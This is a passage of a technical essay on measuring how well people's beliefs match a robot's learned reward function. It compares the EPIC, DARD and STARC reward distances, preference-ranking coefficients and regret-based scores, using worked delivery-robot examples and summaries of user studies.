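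A grid doesn't fix this, because it includes combinations such as ten steps in zero seconds. The scorer needs to compare rewards over things that can really happen. For a set of trajectories, let Σ be the table of covariances between features, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The correlation between the returns is then

r = (w · Σv) / √((w · Σw) × (v · Σv))

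The formula reduces to the cosine when all features vary equally and independently. If steps and seconds always match, the formula treats them as one feature, so the person who believes the robot gets −1 per second receives a perfect score of 1.

Whether to forgive people for confusing two features that go together should depend on why they go together. If each step takes a second because of how the robot's motor works, confusing steps with time is probably harmless. But if every patch of mud on the test maps happens to lie in the shade, a person who thinks the robot dislikes shade, when it really dislikes mud, would also get full marks. That person would be wrong on the first map with dry shade or sunny mud.

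In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tried correlating returns as a baseline and found that it ignores potential shaping only if every trajectory has the same start and end. If the starting points vary, shaping can give the correlation almost any value. In a task where an agent moves along a line, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

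### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to be a distance that is zero for equivalent rewards wherever the robot starts. It is calculated from the rewards of single moves and doesn't require a list of features, so it also applies to a reward that is a neural network.

A world with two squares, one dry and one muddy, illustrates how EPIC works. Each turn, the robot either stays where it is or crosses to the other square. Crossing lowers the reward by 1, and ending the turn in mud lowers it by 3. The discount factor γ is 0.5, to keep the arithmetic simple. Ana and Ben have the same mud and step weights as before. Dev's old bonus was harmless only without discounting, so he gets a new one, derived from a potential of 2 on the dry square and 0 on the muddy one.

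EPIC first *canonicalises* each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward of a move that starts in s, with the action and end state drawn at random. M is the average when the start state is random too. In the two-square world, m(s) is the average reward of the two moves that start on square s, and M is the average over all four moves.

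For Dev, the moves from the dry square have rewards of −1 and −6, so m(dry) = −3.5. The moves from the mud have rewards of 0 and −3, so m(mud) = −1.5. This gives M = −2.5. His reward for going from mud to dry is 0, which becomes 0 − 1.75 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 1. The table shows each reward before and after this step.

| Move | Robot | Ana | Ben | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on dry | 0 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1.55 | −1 → 2 |
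| Dry to mud | −4 → −2 | −8 → −4 | −3.1 → −1.55 | −6 → −2 |
| Mud to dry | −1 → 1 | −2 → 2 | −1 → 0.55 | 0 → 1 |
| Stay in mud | −3 → −1 | −6 → −2 | −2.1 → −0.55 | −3 → −1 |

Dev's column, which looked quite different from the robot's, is now identical to it. A potential on the dry square lowers every reward that starts there and lowers the average m(dry) by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the potential.

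The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the canonical rewards, over moves drawn from a test distribution that the researcher chooses (here, all four moves equally often). It then converts the correlation to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that rise and fall exactly together and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so Ana and Dev both have a distance of 0. Ben has ρ = 0.992 and a distance of 0.06. Carla, who is not in the table, would have a distance of 0.04.

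Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC is always zero for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, and that it limits the regret between optimal policies. Suppose someone designed the robot's behaviour using a person's belief instead of the learned reward R. The return lost, by the standard of R, would be at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the robot's rewards. K measures how well the test distribution covers the two optimal policies' behaviour. If a policy is certain to make a particular move at some moment, and the test distribution gives that move a probability of one quarter, then K must be at least 4. If the test distribution gives the move zero probability, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee. The bound holds under any dynamics, including untested ones, as long as K is large enough for the policies' behaviour under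 those dynamics.

In practice the bound may be too loose to be useful. For Ben it is at least 20, but no behaviour in the two-square world can lose more than 7. Ben's actual regret is 0, because he correctly expects the robot to leave the mud at once and then stay dry. The bound is more useful for showing that regret approaches zero as the distance does.

EPIC counts differences between rewards that may not affect behaviour in a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. A robot that never slips would behave identically under both, but their EPIC distance is 0.27 because one of them would send the robot on a safer path if the floor were slippery. Counting such differences seems right for scoring beliefs about a robot that will move to new places, but if the robot will always stay on the same dry floor, it penalises people for errors that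 don't affect what the robot does.

### DARD: ask about moves that can happen

EPIC averages over all pairs of start and end states, including moves the robot cannot make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function will return a number for this move, but nothing in its training has made that number sensible.

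People's beliefs have the same problem. Imagine three squares in a row, dry, muddy and dry, with the same costs as before. The robot cannot jump over the mud, but its reward function would give −1 for the jump, as for any other crossing onto a dry square. Suppose a person has the reward of every possible move exactly right but guesses +5 for the jump. If all three squares are equally likely in the averages and the seven possible moves count equally in the correlation, this person's EPIC distance is 0.22, while Ben's is only 0.05, even though Ben is wrong about mud the robot can actually enter.

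The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, draws the random moves from a model of the environment instead:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in s and ending up where that action would really lead. M(s, s′) is the average reward for going from a random state within reach of s to a random state within reach of s′. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC.

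In the three-square row, the jump now enters the calculation only through M(s, s′), because the two random squares can lie on opposite sides of the mud. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that this term can include moves that are not quite realistic. If all reachable squares are equally likely, the person who guessed wrong about the jump has a DARD distance of 0.04, slightly less than Ben's 0.05.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, on learned rewards. In one task, where a simulated robot arm reached for a target, a reward function learned from preferences led to poor behaviour (an average return of 33), while one learned directly from reward labels led to good behaviour (82). On moves sampled at random, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the worse function (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). The DARD distances were in the right order,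 at 0.064 for the worse function and 0.050 for the better one.

However, DARD has no regret bound. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that it works badly when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and is rewarded for being near its goal. DARD compares each move with its neighbours, so if their rewards hardly differ, it mostly measures noise.

### STARC: also average over chance

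*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces the most general of these distances, a family called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). Like EPIC and DARD, these distances remove shaping and scale, but they also remove redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without affecting the average. Computing one takes three steps, and the researcher has some freedom in each.

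The first step is to canonicalise. The simplest method needs a fixed policy, which can be any policy at all, such as choosing every action at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the robot follows that policy. Then

c(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the states S′ in which action a might land the robot. Averaging removes redistribution, and the two V terms remove shaping. In the two-square world, a robot that flips a coin each turn has an expected return of −4 from either square, so its move from mud to dry becomes −1 + 4 − 2 = 1. For Dev, the expected returns are −6 from the dry square and −4 from the mud, and the same move becomes 0 + 4 − 3 = 1. These match the EPIC values, as do the other moves, because nothing in this world happens by chance.

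The second step, *normalisation*, divides the canonical rewards by some measure of their size. If that measure is ordinary length, the robot's numbers become 0.63, −0.63, 0.32 and −0.32, and Ben's become 0.67, −0.67, 0.24 and −0.24. The third step measures the distance between the two lists, which is 0.12 for Ben on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. Halving it gives his EPIC distance. If a person thinks the robot cares about nothing, STARC skips the division and leaves the rewards at zero, so this belief also gets a score.

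Unlike EPIC, STARC computes each score for one environment's dynamics. The slippery grid's two reward functions are equivalent on the wet floor and opposite on the dry one, so their STARC distance is 0 with the wet floor's dynamics and the maximum possible with the dry floor's.

In exchange, it offers stronger guarantees. STARC is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the person's reward function ranks policy B at least as high as policy A. Skalse and colleagues prove that switching from A to B can lose, by the robot's standard, at most

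U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × (STARC distance)

where U is a constant for the environment. They call a distance with this property *sound*. STARC is also *complete*, meaning that there is always some switch of this kind that loses at least a fixed multiple of the same product. A small distance therefore rules out large losses, and a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by a limited factor in either direction.

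### What the STARC authors hold against EPIC

Skalse and colleagues accept EPIC's regret bound and extend it from optimal policies to any pair of policies, but they object that it measures regret against the wrong quantity. The bound grows with the size of the rewards, ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn similar returns. If the dry square in the two-square world had a potential of 1,000, the robot would behave as before, but the bound would be about 240 times weaker. When regret is measured against the gap between the best and worst returns, which is the most that the robot's behavior can change its return, EPIC gives no upper bound, whatever the dynamics.

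They also show that EPIC can be above zero for two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment, so a large EPIC distance doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Gleave and colleagues had already given a reason not to expect a lower bound on regret. If the robot lands in a random state whatever it does, no policy is better than any other and regret is always zero, so no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment. STARC avoids this problem by guaranteeing a loss only in the environment it was computed for, which seems a reasonable restriction when that environment is known.

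They object that impossible moves can still affect DARD. In their example, the robot visits three states in a fixed cycle whatever it does, and two rewards differ only on moves outside the cycle. DARD finds a difference between the rewards, although there is none in practice. This seems to depend on their version of DARD, which draws the start and end of each compared move independently. Wulfe and colleagues let the researcher compare only moves that the robot really makes, which removes the difference. But the objection applies to the three squares in a row, where the wrong guess about the impossible jump still raises the distance slightly.

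EPIC, DARD and STARC differ less in practice than in theory. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC. Changing the normalisation and measurement methods raised STARC's correlation to 0.87. A bad choice of these methods could have a much larger effect, and one combination lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation to 0.05.

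Absolute STARC values can also be misleading when the environment is too large to compute them exactly. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, which should be 0, and got 0.90. A random reward scored 1.38 and the exact opposite scored 1.71. The order was right, but a person with a perfect belief could have scored 0.90 instead of 0. A researcher could at least score a shaped copy of the robot's reward and report people's scores relative to it.

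### Measuring a person with one of these distances

All three distances take two complete reward functions as input, but people's beliefs don't take that form. A participant who says that the robot hates mud and likes its charger has given the signs of two rewards but not their sizes. Many reward functions fit that answer, some close to the robot's and others far from it, so the distance would mostly reflect how the researcher filled in the missing values.

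Scoring is easiest in a study like the one by Lee and colleagues, where participants know the features but not their weights. The researcher can ask for the relative weights directly, as in feature sub-selection, and use them to compute the reward the person would assign to any move. The formula also gives a reward for impossible moves, although this may differ from the reward the person would actually assign.

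Someone who can't put numbers on weights may still be able to compare two routes. Wilde and colleagues let people use a slider to show how much they prefer one path to another. They did this to learn what people want, but a researcher could also ask how much the *robot* would prefer one path. A plain choice only rules out some of the possible weights, while an exact slider answer that isn't at either end gives an equation for the weights. Three well-chosen answers like this would determine the delivery robot's weights up to scale. Real answers are noisy, so a researcher would need more of them, and the final distance would include fitting errors as well as the person's own.

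Without agreed features, the researcher would have to fit a reward function to the person's predictions or demonstrations. This raises the same ambiguity that robots face when they learn from people. If two reward functions fit the person's answers equally well but lie at different distances from the robot's, the data don't determine which distance is the person's score. Reporting the range of distances would be more honest.

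The researcher also has to choose the test distribution over moves. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how much the score can depend on this choice. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, far from the usual path, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. A robot trained on Mirage did very badly, but Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on moves by an expert, who never goes near the spot. The distance was 0.017 on random moves and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves, some of which reached the spot.

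A person could easily believe, wrongly, that the delivery robot will abandon its route for any charger it can see. If the test distribution consists of the demonstrations the person watched, and none of them had a charger in view, the distance will be close to 0 despite the error. Gleave and colleagues recommend a distribution that covers all plausible moves broadly while giving little weight to impossible ones. When scoring a person's belief, the distribution should also include moves the robot would never choose, since the person may be wrong about those.

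The scorer has to use the robot's own discount factor and dynamics for both reward functions. Dev's original bonus of +1 and −1 has an EPIC distance of 0 if the scorer sets γ to 1, but not if γ is 0.8. People may also be wrong about the dynamics, such as how often the robot slips. These distances won't detect that, because they compare only the reward functions and use the same dynamics for both.

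A limited search turned up no study that has used EPIC, DARD or STARC to score people's beliefs about a robot's reward. The closest use is in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), which uses EPIC to compare candidate reward functions with each other so that the robot can choose questions that will narrow them down. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares people with reward functions, using a measure that is also unaffected by reward shaping, but the measure is based on rankings of behaviour and tests whether the reward matches what the person wants.

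A pilot study would not be difficult for a robot with a few named features. The researcher could collect relative weights from each participant, compute the cosine and a STARC distance on the same maps, and check whether the two measures rank people the same way. If they do, the cosine is good enough, and it is much easier to explain. Where they disagree, as they would about Dev, the STARC distance better shows whether the person has misunderstood anything that could affect the robot's behavior.

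## How is a belief scored against the robot's preferences between behaviours?

People who can't put a number on a robot's mud penalty may still know which of two routes it would rate higher. At the preference level, the scorer shows a person two behaviours, computes the return of each under the learned reward function, and checks whether the person picked the one with the higher return. The scorer only has to run the reward function on the two behaviours, so this doesn't require a list of features.

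### Counting correct choices

The simplest score is the share of pairs on which the person picks correctly. Sanneman and Shah proposed this test in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* and called it preference elicitation.

For the delivery robot, each pair could consist of a direct route that crosses one, two or three patches of mud and a dry detour that adds 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 steps, which gives 18 pairs. The robot prefers the detour if it adds fewer than three steps per patch. It is indifferent between two patches and six extra steps, so 17 pairs have a right answer. Ana and Dev get all of them right. Ben gets one wrong because he expects the robot to prefer three patches of mud to eight extra steps, although the detour's return is higher by 1. Carla gets four wrong. Ben therefore scores 94 percent and Carla 76 percent, although their errors in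 the mud weight are about the same size.

Someone who guesses will get about half the pairs right, so 76 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones and divides by the total, so guessing scores about 0, while Ben scores 0.88 and Carla 0.53. The person can also sort a whole list of behaviours at once. Sorting 12 behaviours gives an answer for all 66 pairs and is much quicker than asking about each one.

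### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues use a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, called tau-b, to compare a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that a reward function implies. They call the result the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

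Their example is a car whose reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of a safe drive and a 10 percent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. If they agree with the reward function on the other five pairs of these four options, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences between ranks, would be 0.8 for the same two rankings, so a study should state which coefficient it reports.

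Muslimani and colleagues prove that positive scaling never changes the coefficient, and that potential shaping doesn't either if the two behaviours in each pair have the same starting state, or the same probabilities of starting in each state. They also prove that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the coefficient, but only for tasks that go on forever, unlike the delivery robot's.

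A user study tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a simulated agent on a small grid. The agent had to avoid hunger but couldn't eat while thirsty. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly made by an expert, and picked the reward function that fitted the ranking better. Every participant did this under three conditions.

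| What participants saw | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The experiment probably overstates how well the coefficient works, because the "expert" ranking came from the number of time steps without hunger, which also measured the trained agents' performance. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a human's judgements instead, although that human was one of the authors. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target pad in 63 percent of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20 percent if not. The size of that gap is very uncertain because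 one group had six people and the other had five.

### Ranking as the robot would

In these studies the person's own preferences are the standard, and the coefficient measures how good the reward function is. To score a belief, a researcher has to use the learned reward as the standard instead and ask the person to rank the behaviours as they think the robot would. The formula needs no change because it gives the same number whichever ranking comes first.

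The instructions need to specify whose preferences the teacher should rank by. Suppose the teacher with the coffee-carrying robot has noticed that the learned reward ignores laptops. The coefficient will be high if the teacher ranks behaviours as the robot would, but low if the teacher ranks them by personal preference. A researcher who asks a vague question such as "Which is better?" can't tell whether a teacher misunderstands the robot or disagrees with it. Asking for both rankings would solve this and also identify people who assume that the robot shares their preferences.

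Neither study measured how well people understood a reward function. In the first, 91 percent of participants said that one of the conditions with the coefficient helped their understanding most, but nobody tested that understanding. The condition without the coefficient is more informative, because participants had to work out for themselves how each reward function would rank the trajectories. More than half did no better than chance at choosing between the reward functions. Knowing a reward function's exact numbers may therefore not be enough to know how it ranks behaviours.

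### Whole routes and fragments

Dev does well on the 17 pairs because the two routes in each pair share a start and an end, so his progress bonus cancels out. The bonus may not cancel for fragments of routes, which can end in different places. If a researcher shows one step towards the destination and one step away from it, the robot's reward is −1 for each, so they tie. Dev scores them 0 and −2, so the same belief now leads him to say, wrongly, that the robot prefers the step towards its destination.

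Muslimani and colleagues fixed the starting state when they collected the trajectories for their study, because shaping could otherwise have changed the ranking.

Scoring people on fragments can also miss serious errors in their beliefs. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the sums for two equal-length fragments by the same amount. Someone who thinks steps carry no penalty for the delivery robot, but is right about mud and recharging, would therefore get every pair of equal-length fragments right. On the 17 pairs of whole routes, the same person would always choose the dry detour and score 41 percent. If the same person thought each step gave the robot a reward of 1, they would still make no mistakes on equal-length fragments, but they should expect the robot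 to wander forever instead of delivering its package.

### Two meanings of "prefer"

Most people would probably side with Dev about the two steps. A robot that is trying to reach a destination surely prefers a step towards it, even if both steps cost the same. Dev's answer is wrong only if "prefer" refers to the sum of the rewards within the fragment, called its *partial return*. It could also refer to how far the fragment falls short of the best the robot could have done, which is its *regret*. If nothing happens by chance,

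regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the fragment + V(end))

where V is the best possible return from a state onwards. The fragment with the lower regret is the better one.

The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose the robot is five steps from its destination and every route crosses one patch of mud. One fragment shows it taking two steps forward through the mud, and the other shows it taking two dry steps back.

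| | Sum of rewards (robot) | Sum of rewards (Dev) | Regret (robot and Dev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps forward through mud | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two dry steps back | −2 | −4 | 4 |

The robot prefers going back when preferences are measured by partial return, so Dev is wrong, but it prefers going forward when they are measured by regret, so Dev is right. He would be right about every pair of fragments under regret, because his bonus changes the best possible return from each square by exactly the amount needed to cancel the bonus.

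Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or partial return better describes people's choices. They taught 50 people the rewards in a driving game, in which a van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road. The participants then made 1,812 choices between short fragments. The regret model predicted these choices best, though far from perfectly, with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a model that gives both options even odds.

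Researchers can steer people from one reading to the other. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues displayed the partial return or the regret next to each fragment, trained people to work out either quantity, or changed only the question. The table shows how often people's choices matched each reading, first in a control group and then in a group steered towards that reading.

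| Method | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference, perhaps because people were already thinking about decisions. These groups had only nine people each, and the groups in the two rows on training had ten each.

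These results show a problem with using fragments to score beliefs. The participants knew the rewards, because the researchers had taught them and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. Yet the control group in the training experiment would have scored 69 percent on an answer key that used regret and 54 percent, which looks like guessing, on one that used partial return. Even people who had learned the intended reading matched it on only about three quarters of the pairs in the same game. A score of 75 percent may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than a person's belief. A comparison group that knows the exact reward would help to separate the two. However, the participants were stating their own preferences, and people might answer differently if asked about a robot's.

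Chance also makes the question harder. Winning the lottery is better than losing, but buying a ticket is usually a bad decision, so a question about a robot's preferences could be about either its luck or its choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the game's van to a random place. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct people's attention to outcomes. The clearest effect was to move people towards judging decisions instead.

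The easiest solution is to use whole deliveries. Knox and colleagues note that the two readings, partial return and regret, agree if both behaviours have the same start, run until the task is over and involve no chance. If a study needs fragments, it should state which reading it intends. The training used "score so far" for partial return and "biggest possible final score" for the quantity that determines which fragment has less regret, and both phrases would work for a robot. Regret also requires people to know the best way to continue from the end of each fragment, so a person who understands the reward perfectly can still answer wrongly because they misread the map.

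### Testing sizes as well as order

A plain choice between two routes shows which one a person thinks the robot rates higher, but not by how much. The earlier example has three routes: the muddy five-step route, the dry seven-step detour and the imaginary dry five-step route.

| | Dry, five steps | Detour | Muddy, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | −5 | −7 | −8 |
| Ben | −5 | −7 | −7.1 |

Ben ranks the routes correctly, so no choice between two of them will reveal his mistake, but a lottery will. Suppose the alternative to the detour is a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the dry five-step route and a four-in-five chance of the muddy one. The gamble is worth −7.4 to the robot, which is worse than the detour. Ben values the gamble at −6.68 and thinks the robot would take it. Ana would agree with the robot about every such gamble.

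Knox and colleagues use a similar example to show why this matters for behaviour. A robot can play safe and get 0, or take a risk with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Winning is better than playing safe, and playing safe is better than losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the robot should take the risk only if the prize is 11. A test that compares only guaranteed outcomes can't detect a belief that mistakes one prize for the other.

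People often find probabilities difficult, so a researcher might prefer to ask about strength of preference. For the three routes, the researcher could ask how the advantage of the dry five-step route over the detour compares with the advantage of the detour over the muddy route. The first advantage is twice as large as the second for the robot, but Ben would say it is 20 times as large. Asking for the ratio of two differences is also fair to Ana, unlike asking "How many points better is the detour?"

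### Ties and near-ties

If the robot is indifferent between two routes but the test forces people to choose, tau-b counts the pair as a partial disagreement. With one such tie among 18 pairs, someone with a perfect belief would score 17/√(18 × 17) ≈ 0.97. Offering "no preference" as an answer or leaving out the tied pairs fixes this, but leaving them out hides the mistake of someone who wrongly thinks the robot has a strong preference.

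A learned reward function that is a neural network hardly ever gives two behaviours exactly the same return. It might give two nearly identical routes returns of −7.000 and −7.001, and under a strict answer key, half of all guesses about them would be wrong. One solution is to treat any difference below a chosen margin as a tie. Another is to give more weight to pairs with a larger difference in the robot's returns. Weighting each of the 17 pairs in proportion to this difference raises Ben's score from 94 to 98 percent and Carla's from 76 to 89 percent.

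Muslimani and colleagues developed a smooth version of their coefficient to train reward functions, and a scorer could use it too. Each pair counts for tanh(α × gap), positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With α = 1, a gap of 0.1 counts for 0.10, a gap of 1 for 0.76, and a very large gap for almost 1, so a very large gap can't dominate the score as it can with proportional weights. But the result depends on α, and doubling the robot's rewards has the same effect as doubling α. A study should therefore choose α to suit the range of returns in its test.

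### Choosing the pairs

A test that uses only very similar behaviours may miss errors in people's beliefs about other behaviours. Muslimani and colleagues took their 12 trajectories from partly trained agents, four each from agents that performed badly, moderately and well. To check whether 12 were enough, they scored 54 reward functions using small sets of trajectories and again using 1,200. The average correlation between the small-set scores and the 1,200-trajectory scores was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. Twelve may be enough to compare groups of people, but 25 seems safer for comparing individuals.

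Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, produce behaviours in a known order more systematically. They start with a policy that imitates bad examples and improve it in small steps until it matches an expert, keeping policies at roughly even intervals of quality. They then use Spearman's correlation to compare this order with the order a reward function gives, and call the average correlation the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient. The coefficient evaluates reward functions, but the series of policies would also make a good ranking test for people. A researcher who has the robot's learned reward could build such a series more easily by saving the robot's policy at several points in training and computing the returns.

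Sanneman and Shah propose selecting pairs with high *information gain*, meaning those where the person's answer would most narrow down what they believe. These are the pairs on which plausible beliefs divide most evenly between the two answers. If a researcher considers every mud penalty from 1 to 6 equally plausible, and judges each of the 17 pairs separately, the best five are one patch against 4 extra steps, two patches against 8, and three patches against each of 8, 10 and 12.

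| | All 17 pairs | Five most informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 100% |
| Ben | 94% | 80% |
| Carla | 76% | 20% |
| Dev | 100% | 100% |
| Someone who thinks the robot ignores mud | 59% | 80% |

Carla's belief is the same in both columns, but her score drops from 76 to 20 percent. The person who thinks the robot ignores mud does much better than Carla on the five pairs, despite having the worse belief, because the robot prefers the muddy route in four of them. Balancing the answers would reduce this distortion. But when a test chooses each question based on the previous answers, different people get different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable.

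Informative pairs are better for estimating what someone believes than for grading it directly. Carla's answers show that she expects the robot to take four extra steps to avoid one patch of mud, but not ten to avoid two. So her mud penalty must be between 4 and 5, and anyone with a penalty in that range would get 13 of the 17 pairs right. A researcher could estimate each person's belief this way and then score everyone's estimated belief on the same set of pairs.

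## How is a belief scored against the behaviour the reward produces?

The scorer compares the person's prediction with the behaviour that maximises the learned reward. The prediction can be a route they draw or the best route under the weights they state. Scoring it can be difficult because several behaviours may be equally good, some wrong answers are nearly right, and people can make a wrong prediction for reasons unrelated to the reward.

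### One route, any best route, or nearly the best

The strictest ground truth is a single recorded trajectory. If the delivery robot crosses a dry grid of four by three squares from one corner to the opposite one, it needs three steps along and two up, in any order, so there are ten shortest routes, all with a return of −5. Someone with a perfect belief who draws one of the ten at random has a one-in-ten chance of matching the recording, so exact matching would mostly test whether people can guess how the robot's software breaks ties.

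A fairer answer key, like that of Lee and colleagues, accepts every optimal trajectory. A fuller version lists all the optimal actions in every state, including states that the robot's own route never visits. Researchers can also use this version to score predictions about what the robot would do if someone moved it somewhere else.

Even this key treats all wrong answers alike. Among the wrong routes that people drew in an earlier study, Narayan found two that ran through different squares but had the same number of steps and the same amount of mud. Both fit the same misconception, that the reward penalises crossing mud less than taking two steps. Comparing their returns shows that the two routes are equally bad, even though they look like different mistakes when compared square by square.

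The most lenient key allows lost return up to a set tolerance. If the best route has a return of −7 and the tolerance is 1, a muddy route with a return of −8 still passes.

### Scoring by lost return

Scorers can also skip the pass mark and report the regret, which here is the best possible return minus the return of the person's route, both under the robot's reward. One of the tests in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* asks people to demonstrate the behaviour they think is optimal for the robot. Its score is

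score = 1 − (best return − return of the person's route) / (best return)

An optimal demonstration scores 1. The formula works well if returns are positive, but the delivery robot's are often negative. If the best route has a return of −7 and the person draws one with −8, the person's score is 1 − 1/(−7) = 1.14, which is higher than the score for the best route. Adding a reward for completing a delivery also changes the score, even though the robot takes the same route and the person makes the same mistake. With a reward of 10, the returns become 3 and 2 and the score is 0.67. With a reward of 100, the score is 0.99.

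*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) measures how well robots learn people's rewards and uses a random policy as the zero point. Adapted to a person's prediction, its formula is

score = (return of the person's route − random return) / (best return − random return)

If a robot that wanders at random has an average return of −20 by the time it reaches the destination, the muddy route scores 12/13 = 0.92. A reward for completing the delivery now cancels out, so it doesn't affect the score. The remaining weakness is that random wandering can have an extremely low return on a large map, which pushes the score of every sensible answer close to 1.

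Adding up regret over several maps assumes that a loss of 1 is equally serious on all of them. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), which uses regret to find a robot's worst failures, objects to this. One wasted step is probably stronger evidence about a person's understanding on a three-step delivery than on a fifty-step one.

Regret can show differences that the number of optimal answers doesn't. Narayan taught 39 people to predict how two robots would behave, one carrying packages and one that could ride a skateboard, and 30 of them returned for another test a day or so later. In that test, the number of optimal answers didn't differ significantly between the two robots (p = 0.20), but the regret did (p = 0.007). Some of the difference in regret may come from scale, though, because the robots have different rewards and the same kind of mistake can lose more reward with one than with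 the other.

The units of regret also need explaining. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) taught 206 people with demonstrations and then measured the regret of their predictions. The average was 0.42 for people who saw only demonstrations and 0.24, or 43 percent lower, for people who also got tests, feedback and remedial lessons. For the delivery robot, the average over all groups was 0.18. The study scales the reward weights to length 1, so each step lowers the reward by about 0.21, and people's routes were apparently a little less than one step worse than the best ones.

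### A limit on the worst mistake

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, design a kind of driving test for robots. Their standard is the human's reward function, and the test checks whether the robot's policy is good enough by that standard. Scoring a belief about the robot reverses the roles. The learned reward R becomes the standard, and the policy on trial, π′, is the one the person expects. This policy is *ε-aligned* if

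V*(s) − V′(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where V*(s) is the best possible return from state s, V′(s) is the return from following π′, and R determines both. If ε is 0, the expected policy has to be optimal everywhere.

Requiring this in every state is stricter than limiting average regret. Someone who thinks the mud penalty is 5 instead of 3 will expect the robot to take four extra steps to avoid a patch, for a loss of 1. If a delivery includes six of these patches in a row, the loss from the starting point is 6, even if the person is right about every other delivery. A researcher therefore has to choose ε to suit the length of the robot's tasks as well as the size of its rewards.

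Brown and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, behaviour that is optimal under one is ε-aligned under the other in any environment. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the guarantee allows a difference of only 0.05. People can be much further off than this and still predict the robot's behaviour perfectly, as Ana does with all her weights doubled.

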